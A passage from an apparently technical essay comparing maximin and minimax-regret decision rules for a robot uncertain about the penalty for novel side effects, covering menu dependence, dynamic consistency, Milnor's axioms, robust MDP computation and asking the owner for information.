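The reply explains why A's regret should rise, but not why staying put should now rank above A. At every combination of penalties, the difference in value between A and staying put is the same whether or not B exists. If the user prefers A to staying put when those are the only plans, adding B gives the user no reason to reverse that preference. A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind if it carries information, as when a second path turns out to be a neighbour's shortcut over the same soil, but B carries no information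 about the ground A crosses.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that a person does not reduce to one set of probabilities. He proposes to detect ambiguity in people's choices by checking whether their preference between two options reverses when the other options on the menu change. A robot that averaged over a prior would never reverse its preferences in this way.

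Comparing plans two at a time would avoid the reversal in this example. The robot would choose A, because A's largest regret is 5 against 10 for staying put, and 14 against 16 for B. But pairwise comparison can produce a cycle. Suppose X is worth 6, 3 and 0 in three possible states, Y is worth 0, 6 and 3, and Z is worth 3, 0 and 6. Between X and Y, the largest regret is 3 for X and 6 for Y, so the robot prefers X. By the same reasoning, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X, so it has no best plan.

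### Long lists and decoys

A planner that considers thousands of routes will often find two good ones that cross different kinds of unknown ground. Adding more routes worth 10 does not raise A's largest regret above W, so for a robot that chooses outright, most of the damage comes from the first good alternative.

Randomising avoids this problem only when there are few routes. If W is 15 and there are two such routes worth 10 each, a robot that tosses a coin between them has a largest expected regret of 7.5. Staying put has a largest regret of 10, so the robot sets out. With four routes, the worst case is that only one kind of ground is harmless. A robot that picks a route at random then incurs an average penalty of 11.25. Any chance of setting out therefore raises its largest expected regret above 10, so it stays put.

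The list of plans also depends on how long the robot searches. A robot that searches for a second might find only A and deliver the parcel, while one that searches for a minute also finds B and does not deliver it. Extra search normally improves the chosen plan or leaves it unchanged, but here it can prevent the delivery.

Other people can exploit this. Someone who wants the robot to stay at home could give it a map showing B. An added option can also act as a decoy that makes the robot bolder. Suppose A is the only route and W is 25. The largest regret is 15 for A and 10 for staying put, so the robot stays. A supplier then adds the option of towing a trailer across the same ground, which is worth 18 and disturbs two units. The robot won't choose this option, because its largest regret is 32. But staying put now has a largest regret of 18, which occurs if the ground is harmless, while A's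 is still 15, so the robot takes A.

A designer can prevent this by fixing a list of plans for comparison in advance, while letting the robot choose from any plans it finds. If the list contains only A and staying put, the robot still takes A after discovering B. The designer then has to justify the list, which may omit important plans because it was written before the robot saw its surroundings.

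### Changing course midway

An agent's options also shrink as it acts. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether the agent should still measure its regret against plans that its earlier steps have ruled out.

In their example, a student has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be easy or hard. She enjoys each day of play. If the exam is hard, she gains from having studied on both days and loses from not having studied at all. The following values fit their assumptions:

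| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 8 | 1 | 9 |

At the start, the student plans to play today and study tomorrow. By the second day, she has learned nothing new about the exam, but she can no longer study on both days. If she drops the option of studying on both days from the comparison, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 3 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 9 for playing, so she studies as planned.

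The robot can change course in the same way. Suppose it knows of both A and B and decides not to deliver, but it drives to the edge of A's ground to wait, which puts B out of reach. If it then recalculates regret using only the plans that remain, it will decide to cross A's ground.

Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that learns nothing new and always uses the original list has no such reversals. Each plan's regret stays the same, so a plan with the smallest regret on the whole list still has the smallest among those that remain. They also show that an agent that ignores forgone options cannot always avoid reversals. At the edge of A's ground, the robot can wait or cross, whether or not B ever existed. Its original plan was to wait if B existed and to cross if it didn't. A robot that ignores B does the same thing in both cases, so it abandons its plan in one of them.

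Consequentialist decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what it can still do. This seems right if a wall has collapsed across B, since the user gains nothing if the robot refuses A because B used to be open. An agent can also anticipate its own change of mind. A student who knows that she will play on the second day compares studying on both days with playing on both days. The largest regret is 8 for studying and 9 for playing, so she starts studying at once.

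### When the agent learns on the way

Keeping the original list is not enough if new information arrives. Suppose A is the only route, w is either 0 (worthless ground) or 15 (a seedbed), and the robot has a seedbed sensor that is right 90% of the time. Planning to follow the sensor gives an expected regret of 1 if the ground is worthless and 0.5 if it is a seedbed, which is much better than ignoring the sensor.

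The sensor then reports a seedbed. Because it is fallible, both weights are still possible. If the robot recalculates, the largest regret is 5 for crossing and 10 for staying put, just as it was without a sensor, so the robot crosses. The owner of Savage's ladder has the same problem. Minimax regret favours following the test if the owner settles on a plan beforehand. But an owner who recalculates after a clean result replaces the ladder anyway, because the largest regret is 9 for using it and 2 for replacing it.

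In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) avoid this problem by having the decision-maker, who does not know how informative the data are, choose a rule for interpreting them before seeing any. If she minimised regret afresh after each result, the worst-case quality of the data could differ from one result to the next, and more data would not reduce her largest regret. Che, Li and Luo prefer minimax regret to maximin because the worst case under maximin is that the data are useless, so she would ignore them.

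Halpern and Leung instead give each probability distribution that the agent considers possible a score between 0 and 1, and multiply the expected regret under it by that score. In one version, the agent lowers the scores of distributions that made the evidence unlikely. A warning from the robot's sensor is nine times as likely over a seedbed as over worthless ground, so after a warning the seedbed hypothesis has a score of 1 and the harmless one 1/9. The largest weighted regret is 5 for crossing but only 1.1 for staying put, so the robot keeps to its plan and doesn't cross.

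These scores do not guarantee consistency in every problem. Halpern and Leung's exact condition for consistency is separability, which requires that the agent can calculate a plan's regret before the news from its regrets after each possible piece of news. They also give a condition on beliefs, rectangularity, that is sufficient when the comparison list stays fixed. Roughly, rectangularity requires that if the agent thinks one belief possible after a warning and another possible after an all-clear, its initial beliefs include the combination of the two.

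Rectangularity has a serious drawback for the robot without scores. After a warning, the robot can't rule out that the ground is certain to be harmless, and after an all-clear, it can't rule out that the ground is certain to be a seedbed. Rectangularity requires it to allow for both at once, which would mean that the sensor is always wrong. A robot that did so would be consistent, but only because it would ignore the sensor from the start.

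### Milnor's conditions

Menu dependence would be a decisive objection if another rule avoided it without drawbacks of its own. In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) studied the drawbacks of several rules for choices in which the chooser has no idea which state is the true one. He asked which conditions each rule satisfies.

Besides maximin and minimax regret, he considered equal weighting, which treats every listed state as equally likely, and a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Under Hurwicz's rule, a plan's score is

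α × (its lowest value) + (1 − α) × (its highest value),

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures pessimism. With α at 1, the rule is maximin.

All four rules satisfy Milnor's basic conditions. They rank all the options, ignore the names of options and states, and place an option that is better in every state above its rival. Changing the unit or zero of the whole utility scale does not affect the ranking, and neither does adding an option that another option matches or beats in every state. Nor do the rules reverse a strict preference because of arbitrarily small changes in value. They differ on four further conditions:

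| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz's rule | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one state does not matter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting a state into identical copies does not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

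No rule satisfies all of these conditions together. The robot's choice between crossing and staying put shows why when w is either 0 or 15. Crossing is worth 10 or −5, and staying put is worth 0 in both states. Adding 7 to both plans in the second state makes crossing worth 10 or 2 and staying put worth 0 or 7. If the names of states do not matter, staying put ranks equal to an imaginary plan worth 7 or 0. Crossing beats that plan in both states, so it must also beat staying put if adding the imaginary plan does not change the ranking.

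Repeating this argument for other values leads to equal weighting. But suppose the designer lists three seedbeds, planted with carrots, lettuces and beans, each with a penalty of 15. The average value of crossing falls from 2.5 to −1.25, and the robot stays put because the designer described the same possibility in more detail. Anyone who wants to rule out this effect has to give up another condition.

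Puppe and Schlag (2006) distinguish maximin from minimax regret in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. They keep most of Milnor's conditions, including those on copies and coin tosses, and show that maximin is the only rule that also satisfies both full menu independence and Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, which concerns mixtures with an outcome that is the same in every state.

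Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies both a weaker form of menu independence and a stronger condition on mixtures, in which the added outcome may differ from state to state. Under the weaker form, a new plan can change the ranking of the others only if it is the sole best plan in some state. B is the sole best plan when the penalty is high on A's ground but not on B's. A second route over A's ground, worth 9 and just as damaging, would always be worse than A, so adding it could not stop the robot.

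The proofs also require the ranges of possible values in different states to overlap. If every outcome in one state is worse than every outcome in another, a rule that ignores one of those states can satisfy the same axioms. The robot's ranges overlap if staying put is worth 0 and the detour is worth 6 at every weight. They do not overlap if an unavoidable hum carries a penalty of 0 at one weight and 1,000 at another, so the axioms do not single out either maximin or minimax regret in that case.

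Stoye later brought these results closer to the modern theory of choice under ambiguity. As Puppe and Schlag explain, his manuscript *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (2007) builds on Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms to compare averaging, maximin and minimax regret in one framework. It strengthens Milnor's continuity condition and lets the chooser group states with the same outcomes. Stoye's 2011 paper does the same for several versions of minimax regret and extends one of them to choosers who can randomise. Puppe and Schlag point out that Gilboa and Schmeidler assume menu independence in their framework, so their theorem is not an argument for it.

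### What each rule gives up

A designer who chooses equal weighting has to find the right list of states. That may be possible for a die, but an unfamiliar kind of ground has no natural list of possible values.

Hurwicz's rule looks like an attractive compromise. If w lies between −G and W, crossing scores 10 − αW + (1 − α)G. If α is one half, the robot crosses when the midpoint of the range is below 10, as it does under minimax regret when the only plans are crossing and staying put. Hurwicz's rule also handles the second route better than minimax regret does. If W is 15 and there are no bonuses, A scores 2.5, B scores 1.5 and staying put scores 0, so the robot takes A whether or not B exists.

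But Hurwicz's rule, like maximin, depends on where the designer puts the zero of a feature. It can also penalise hedging. In the earlier case of two direct routes, exactly one of which crosses a seedbed, let α be one quarter. Each route scores 6.25, but a coin toss between them scores only 2.5, even though the robot ends up on one of the two routes. Finally, the score needs finite values of W and G unless α is 0 or 1.

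The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst cases. A post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, gives a short proof that any rule meeting some mild conditions must do this. Suppose plan A is worth 0, 0 and 10 in three states, and plan B is worth 10, 10 and 0. Neither plan's value changes between the first two states, so the chooser can merge them, which leaves 0 and 10 for A and 10 and 0 for B. If the names of states do not matter, A and B are equally good. B is also as good as a plan C worth 0, 10 and 10, since only the order differs. A must therefore rank equal to C, although C is better in the middle state and worse in none.

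The proof assumes that the ranking of two plans does not depend on what else is available. When these two plans are the only options, minimax regret favours the better one, because its largest regret is 0 and the other's is 10. Menu dependence therefore has some benefit as well as a drawback.

Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rule for statistical decisions should have and notes that none of the common rules has them all. His iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only in problems that meet certain conditions, and he gives examples to show that he cannot drop those conditions.

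A designer's choice between maximin and minimax regret depends partly on which input is easier to control. Maximin requires a sensible zero point for each feature, which the designer can sometimes set once, for example by measuring changes from the starting state. Minimax regret requires a sensible list of plans, which the designer can check by hand if the robot has three known routes. If a planner generates new routes every second, the designer has to fix a separate comparison list or accept that finding another delivery route may cause the robot to refuse the delivery.

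## Computing both rules in multi-step problems, and how they compared in tests

So far the robot has chosen among a handful of routes, which a table was enough to compare, but larger problems have too many policies for a table. With 10 states and 5 possible actions in each, there are 5^10, or almost 10 million, policies that always take the same action in the same state, and infinitely many that randomise. Finding the best policy without listing them all is usually easy under maximin and often hard under minimax regret.

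### Visitation frequencies

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later actions counting for less. An action taken t steps from now counts as γ^t of an action, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a robot that crosses the same lawn at every step forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for crossing. If it crosses with probability 0.3 at each step, the frequency is 3.

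A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action, written r · f. The value is therefore linear in both the rewards and f. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because changing what the robot does in one state also changes how often it reaches the others. The frequencies already include this effect. For a novel feature, effect(plan) is the sum of each frequency times the change the action causes in that feature, so the formula U = V − w × effect still holds.

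A table of non-negative numbers f(s, a) corresponds to a policy exactly when the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in. This gives one linear equation for each state. Dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, the planner therefore has to find only 50 numbers.

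Let R be the uncertainty set, now a set of whole reward functions, and let g be the frequencies of a rival policy. The two rules become:

maximin: choose f to maximise [min over r in R of r · f]

minimax regret: choose f to minimise [max over r in R and over g of (r · g − r · f)].

### Solving for maximin

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves very large ones. If linear inequalities describe R, finding the worst reward for a fixed f is a linear program. Duality, a standard result, turns this minimisation into a maximisation, so one larger linear program finds both the best f and its worst reward.

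The problem is even simpler if each reward has a separate range. Frequencies are never negative, so in the worst case every reward is at the bottom of its range, and the planner solves an ordinary MDP with those rewards. This is the multi-step version of the earlier result that a maximin robot behaves as if its designer had set the penalty to W.

If w is unbounded in both directions, the linear program becomes ordinary planning with one added constraint, effect(plan) = 0. The ban on novel effects is therefore also easy to compute.

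### Solving for minimax regret

A planner can restate minimax regret as the problem of finding the smallest number δ for which some f satisfies

r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every reward r in R and every rival g.

There are infinitely many of these constraints, but most are redundant because regret is highest at a corner of R, and at each corner the planner only needs to compare its policy with the best one there. With one novel feature, R has two corners, w = −G and w = W. The planner solves an ordinary MDP at each corner and then a linear program with two constraints, so minimax regret takes little more computation than maximin.

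However, k novel features with separate ranges give 2^k corners, which is 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty. Regan and Boutilier let the reward for every state and action vary separately, so even their small problems, with 50 rewards, have about 10^15 corners.

They therefore add constraints only as the planner needs them, a method called Benders decomposition. A master problem finds the best policy against a short list of rewards and rivals. A subproblem then searches all of R for the reward and rival that most damage that policy, and the planner adds this pair to the list. The robot's choice between crossing and staying put, with w between 0 and 15 and probability p of crossing, takes three rounds:

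1. The planner starts with a policy that always crosses. The subproblem finds that a weight of 15 does the most damage, with staying put as the rival. Crossing with probability p has a regret of 5p in that case, so the planner adds the constraint 5p ≤ δ.
2. The master problem sets p to 0, which brings δ down to 0. The subproblem finds that if the ground is worthless, this policy has a regret of 10 against crossing. The planner adds 10(1 − p) ≤ δ.
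3. The master problem balances the two constraints at p = 2/3, where δ is 10/3. The subproblem finds no weight with a higher regret, so the planner stops.

The planner can also stop early and still know how good its policy is. The master problem considers only some of the constraints, so its δ is never above the true minimax regret. The subproblem gives the current policy's actual largest regret, which is never below the minimax regret. In the second round, these lower and upper limits were 0 and 10. Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the limits closed quickly at first on 20 random problems.

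The slow part is the subproblem. It requires choosing r and g together, and the product r · g makes it non-convex, so a search that moves in small improving steps can stop at the wrong answer. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action that records whether the rival takes that action in that state. Software for solving such programs may have to try a great many combinations, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that computing exact minimax regret this way is feasible only for small MDPs.

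Their approximation lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. In their tests, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in the largest regret of a given policy did not grow with the size of the problem. But the approximation can only understate the largest regret, so a designer who wants a guarantee that no policy could have done better by more than δ still has to solve the exact subproblem.

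### One weight for the whole plan, or a new one at each step

Most planning software works backwards from the end, using the values of later states to choose the action before them. This procedure can compute maximin when the unknown rewards at different steps are independent, because the planner can then find the worst reward at each step separately and add them up.

The same penalty weight w applies every time a side effect changes a given feature, so it links the penalties at different steps. Suppose a robot must go through a door to make a delivery. It opens the door, an effect of +1, and then closes it, an effect of −1. The owner might want the door open or shut, so w lies between −W and W. For any single weight, the total penalty is w × 1 + w × (−1) = 0. If an adversary can change the weight between the two steps, it sets w to W when the door opens and to −W when the door closes. The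 penalty is then W at each step, for a total of 2W.

When W is 15, the worst value of the delivery is 10 if the weight stays the same and −20 if it can change between steps. A maximin robot that plans step by step therefore refuses to use the door, although no possible owner would object to its doing so. Taking the minimum at each step, which kept the robot safe in Lavaland, would have this effect. Letting the weight change also distorts regret, so that the largest regret appears to be 20 instead of 0 for making the delivery and 40 instead of 10 for staying put.

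The linear program for maximin avoids the error because it uses a single w for the whole plan, but discounting still causes a smaller problem. If γ is 0.95, closing the door one step later counts for only 0.95 times as much as opening it, so the plan has a remaining effect of 0.05. If w is limited to W = 15, the penalty for this is at most 0.75, but if w has no limit, maximin forbids opening a door even if the robot closes it afterwards. A designer can avoid this by not discounting the novel feature in problems that are certain to end.

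Minimax regret has a further difficulty, which arises even if only one reward is unknown. Suppose the robot must first drive to the edge of the unknown ground, where it can cross or turn back. Staying at home is worth 0, crossing is worth 10 − w, with w either 0 or 15, and turning back at the edge is worth −1 because of the wasted trip. Consider the policy of driving to the edge and turning back:

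| Loss compared with the best plan | w = 0 | w = 15 | Worst case for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the edge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turning back there | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Whole policy | 11 | 1 | 12 if added up |

The policy's largest regret is 11. Adding the worst cases of the two steps gives 12, because the sum assumes a seedbed on the way out but worthless ground at the edge. Under maximin, the same policy is worth −1 either way, and splitting it into steps does no harm. Regret behaves differently because the regret of an early step depends on how much the best plan could have gained later. The unknown weight therefore affects both steps, although the robot encounters the ground only once. For this reason, Regan and Boutilier avoid splitting regret and require the same choice of reward throughout.

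### A direct comparison with questions

Regan and Boutilier also compared the rules in a setting where the planner could ask about the rewards. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew each true reward at random and put a random range around it. At each turn, the planner computed a policy and asked one of the midpoint questions described earlier, so each answer halved the range of one reward.

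The tests paired each rule with two ways of choosing which question to ask. One halves the widest remaining range, wherever it occurs. The other, called the current solution strategy, multiplies the width of each range by how often the relevant policies visit that state and action, and asks about the largest result. Under minimax regret, the relevant policies are the planner's own and the rival that beats it by the most. Maximin has no rival policy, so the strategy uses only the planner's own.

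The tests measured each of the four combinations' worst-case value, largest possible regret, and true regret, which is the actual shortfall under the reward that the planner could not see. Minimax regret with the current solution strategy did best. On average, its largest possible regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards, which proved that the planner's policy was optimal. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the planner needed the rest to prove that it was optimal.

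The planner reached this result while still knowing little about most of the rewards. Its questions left the reward ranges at 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% when the minimax-regret planner always halved the widest range. The planner asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. If neither the planner's policy nor the rival policy visits a state, learning the reward there cannot reduce the regret.

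More surprisingly, except in the early stages, this combination also had a better worst-case value than either maximin planner, even though maximin maximises worst-case value. Its questions raised the lower limits on the rewards that mattered. Better questions probably explain only part of its lower true regret. Halving the widest range produces the same questions under either rule, yet Regan and Boutilier report that the minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than the maximin policies. This is probably partly because maximin neglects possible gains.

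The other test concerned a computer system that shares three indivisible units of resource between two servers, each with three levels of demand. The 9 combinations of demand and 10 possible allocations give 90 states, and each of the 10 actions chooses a new allocation. The planner was given the constraint that more resource never makes a server worse off, but only ranges for how much each server gains. Each answer took a lot of computation because a server had to run simulations to work it out.

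| Resource-allocation test | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 900 rewards that questions touched | 12% | 68% |
| Approximate number of rewards | 107 | 612 |

Both planners used the current solution strategy. Minimax regret again did better than maximin on all three measures. With minimax regret, the largest regret and the true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Regan and Boutilier used the approximate subproblem here, which took under 3 seconds each time.

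These results are good evidence for minimax regret as a guide to asking questions, but weaker evidence about side effects. Every reward had finite limits, the true reward always lay within them, and the simulated user never gave a wrong answer. None of the rewards represented a side effect, and Regan and Boutilier did not test how either rule behaves when the limits are very wide. They also gave each state and action its own unknown reward, whereas the robot has one unknown weight that applies wherever it disturbs the ground. That makes the robot's computation easier, and it can learn more from a single answer.

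### When the agent also doesn't know what its actions do

So far the planner has known the effects of its actions and been unsure only of their value. Often it is unsure of both, as when a robot doesn't know whether the ice on a pond will hold. Researchers call an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities a robust or uncertain MDP.

The usual simplifying assumption is rectangularity, meaning that what is true of one action in one state does not restrict what can be true elsewhere. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that rectangularity lets planners find maximin policies efficiently by adapting the ordinary step-by-step methods. He also points out that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to justify to a doctor or a patient.

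Rectangularity does little to make minimax regret easier to compute. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that minimising the largest regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard even under this assumption. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, such as deciding whether any setting of many yes-or-no switches satisfies a list of conditions. A fast method for a coNP-hard problem would do the same for problems such as proving that no setting works. The result holds even if each unknown is just which of two states an action leads to. Even checking whether a given policy keeps regret below a given level is coNP-hard.

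Engelen and colleagues also show that the worst transition probability need not lie at the end of its range. In their example, γ is 0.5, and the agent's action leads to a dead end with an unknown probability x and otherwise to a state worth 2. Policy 1 can return from the dead end to the start and try again, while policy 2 gets nothing there. Their values are

policy 1: (1 − x) / (1 − x/4), policy 2: 1 − x.

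The two policies are worth the same if x is 0 or 1. In between, policy 1 is worth more by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is largest, at about 0.072, when x is about 0.54. A planner that checked only the ends of the range would miss this difference. Checking only the ends works for penalty weights because a policy's value is linear in w, but value is not linear in the probability of an event that the agent may face repeatedly.

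Maximin also becomes hard to compute if the unknowns are not independent. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, consider an adversary that can make only a limited number of states behave worse than expected. This is often more realistic than letting everything go wrong at once, but they prove that it makes finding the maximin policy NP-hard.

The following table applies to an agent that can randomise. The rows about weights and rewards assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities.

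| What the agent doesn't know | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty weight within finite limits | One linear program | Two ordinary MDPs and one linear program |
| k penalty weights with separate limits | One linear program | Up to 2^k corners to check |
| A separate reward for every state and action | One ordinary MDP | Mixed-integer subproblems, exact only for small problems |
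| Independent transition probabilities | Efficient step-by-step methods | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Linked transition probabilities | NP-hard in general | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

### An approximation for regret

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) presents a practical method for problems with uncertain costs and transitions. The method starts from a finite sample of possible MDPs and finds the best policy for each. In a single MDP, a policy's regret is the sum of its expected losses at each step, so a planner can compute it step by step. The loss at a step is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

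Planning gets harder when the planner also takes the worst case, because an adversary may switch to a different MDP at each step. Rigter and colleagues let it switch only every n steps. If n is 2, the penalties for opening and closing the door cancel when the robot does both in the same block, because one weight applies to both actions, but not when it opens the door at the end of one block and closes it at the start of the next. Longer blocks give the adversary less freedom but take longer to compute.

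In a medical test, a patient had one of 20 levels of health on each of 7 days, and the planner chose among three treatments without knowing how the patient would respond. Rigter and colleagues generated 250 such problems, each with 15 possible MDPs. They scored each method by its largest regret, divided by that of the worst method on the same problem. With policies that did not randomise within a block, the results were:

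| Length of block | Average score (lower is better) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.60 | 5 seconds |
| 2 steps | 0.54 | 21 seconds |
| 3 steps | 0.50 | 78 seconds |

An older approximation, which compares each action only with the one that has the smallest immediate penalty, scored between 0.88 and 0.91 for the same block lengths. An exact mixed-integer method for policies without randomness or memory did not finish within 10 minutes. Rigter and colleagues also tested rescue missions across a grid with hidden swamps and an underwater glider in uncertain currents. Their method generally had a lower maximum regret than the step-by-step maximin planner, as expected, because it was designed to minimise that quantity.

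Rigter and colleagues originally claimed, incorrectly, that blocks of one step gave an exact answer when the uncertainties were independent. Rigter acknowledges the error in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023), and they attached a correction to their paper the same year. The robot that turns back at the edge of the ground shows how such a claim can fail, since its only uncertainty is a single weight and adding up the steps still gives 12 instead of 11. The method is still useful as an approximation, and it tends to overstate regret, which is safer than understating it.

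### Preparing several policies

Another way to reduce regret is to prepare more than one policy and choose among them after learning the facts. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) imagine a rescue team that trains for a few possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the actual layout shortly before it sets out. The team can't rehearse a separate plan for every layout, so it wants the best set of k plans.

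Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies with no memory of earlier steps. They exclude memory because a policy that could use it to identify the layout would amount to several policies in one. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even if k is 1, and they offer an exact algorithm, KAPS, that searches on two levels. The outer search divides the possible MDPs into groups that share a policy. There are 16,383 ways to divide 15 MDPs between two policies. The inner search finds the best shared policy for each group by gradually restricting the actions it may take.

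KAPS can discard many divisions early, because adding another MDP to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret. If two MDPs conflict badly, every group that contains both will have high regret. Across the test problems, moving from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. For a single policy, KAPS found solutions about as good as those of existing methods or better, and proved them optimal much more often.

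Engelen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a faster, approximate method. They divided the range of two unknown quantities into 100 cells, found the best policy for the middle of each cell, and used a clustering program to pick a few representative policies. The table shows the largest regret they found in 1,000 random environments, averaged over three runs:

| Problem | States | 1 policy | 2 policies | 10 policies | Time to prepare |
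|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 98 | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 44 seconds |
| Large drone | 1,813 | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 39 minutes |
| Data-centre cooling | 330 | 14.28 | 3.86 | 0.80 | 46 minutes |

The highest possible value is 100 in the drone problems and 2,080 in the data-centre problem, so even one policy did well. The true largest regret may be higher, because 1,000 samples can miss the worst environment. These figures assume that the agent always picks the best policy in its set. When the agent had to find that policy by trial and error in the data-centre problem, it identified the best of ten in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, though by then its choice was almost as good.

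The robot with no detour needs to prepare only two policies, crossing and staying put, and it would have no regret if it learned w before setting out. But it can't learn w by trial and error, because after crossing a seedbed it sees only flattened soil, and someone has to tell it how bad the damage was. A drone, by contrast, can test a policy by seeing whether it lands.

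## Asking the user about a novel effect

A robot that cannot learn the penalty weight w by trial and error may still be able to ask for it. Take the choice between crossing, worth 10 − w, and staying put, with no detour, and add a third plan. The robot asks the owner for the true weight at a cost of 1, then crosses if w is below 10 and otherwise stays put. Assume for now that the owner knows the answer and gives it truthfully. If w can be anything from 0 to 1,000, the plans compare as follows:

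| Plan | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 1,000 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −990 | −990 | 990 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under maximin, the robot doesn't ask, because the worst answer is that crossing would be very harmful. It would then stay put, as it would have done anyway, and asking would only have lowered its reward. Under minimax regret, the robot asks and then does whatever is best for the true weight, so it falls short of the best plan by exactly 1 at every weight.

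The result for minimax regret doesn't depend on the bounds. If the largest penalty W grows without limit, so does the regret of crossing, but the largest regret is still 10 for staying put and 1 for asking. If possible bonuses are unlimited too, crossing, staying put and every mixture of them have infinite regret, while asking still has a regret of 1. An accurate answer can therefore replace the bounds that minimax regret otherwise needs. It doesn't improve the maximin result here, because even if asking didn't reduce the reward, it would only tie with staying put.

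### What an answer is worth

Each rule implies a limit on how much value the robot would give up for a complete and correct answer. Under minimax regret, a robot that knows w has no regret except the value it gave up to ask, so it will give up at most the lowest maximum regret it could achieve without asking. Under maximin, the robot finds the value of the best plan at each weight and takes the lowest of these values. It will give up at most the difference between that number and the worst-case value it can already guarantee.

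When the options are crossing and staying put, the best plan is worth least, 0, if w is 10 or more. Staying put already guarantees 0, so the difference is zero.

Under maximin, an answer does have value if the robot would otherwise have to hedge. In the earlier case of two direct routes, exactly one of which crossed a seedbed, the robot could guarantee at most 2.5, by tossing a coin. If the owner says which route is harmless, the robot takes it and gets 10, so the answer is worth 7.5. For the same reason, learning which of two utility functions was right would be worth 2 to the machine that settled for a compromise between them.

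The table assumes that the robot can randomise:

| Situation | Highest price under maximin | Highest price under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cross or stay put, w from 0 to 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Cross or stay put, w from 0 up | 0 | 10 |
| Detour open, w from 0 up | 0 | 4 |
| Cross or stay put, any w | 0 | Any finite price |
| Two routes, exactly one over a seedbed | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The fourth row shows a weakness of minimax regret. If w has no upper or lower bound, the robot will ask even when the question costs the owner a million times the value of the delivery.

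*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) uses maximin to choose questions for a system that recommends options to a user. In one version, the system chooses a fixed number of comparisons before it gets any answers, picking those that give its final recommendation the highest worst-case utility. This can work when different recommendations do badly under different preferences. For the robot with no detour, no question about the ground would raise the worst-case utility.

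An agent needs probabilities to calculate the average value of an answer. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent takes the average utility it expects after the answer, then subtracts the utility of acting now and the utility lost by asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. Suppose the robot thinks weights of 0 and 15 are equally likely. Crossing has an average utility of 2.5, while learning the weight first raises the average to 5, so the robot would give up as much as 2.5 in utility to learn it. This is also the expected regret of crossing, which has a 50% chance of yielding 5 less than the best action. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask a question instead of acting.

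If the robot instead puts the chance of a seedbed at 5%, the answer is worth only 0.25, and the robot crosses without asking. Under minimax regret, it would ask no matter how unlikely the seedbed was, so it can bother its owner with questions that a sensible person would skip.

Asking also reduces the robot's reward more when there are many novel features. Suppose the only useful route changes n of them, their penalties have no upper limit, and each question reduces the reward by 1. In the worst case, the owner says that the first n − 1 are harmless and the last is not, so the robot has lost n without gaining anything. With more than 10 features, staying put has the smaller maximum regret, so the robot doesn't start asking.

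### Choosing which features to ask about

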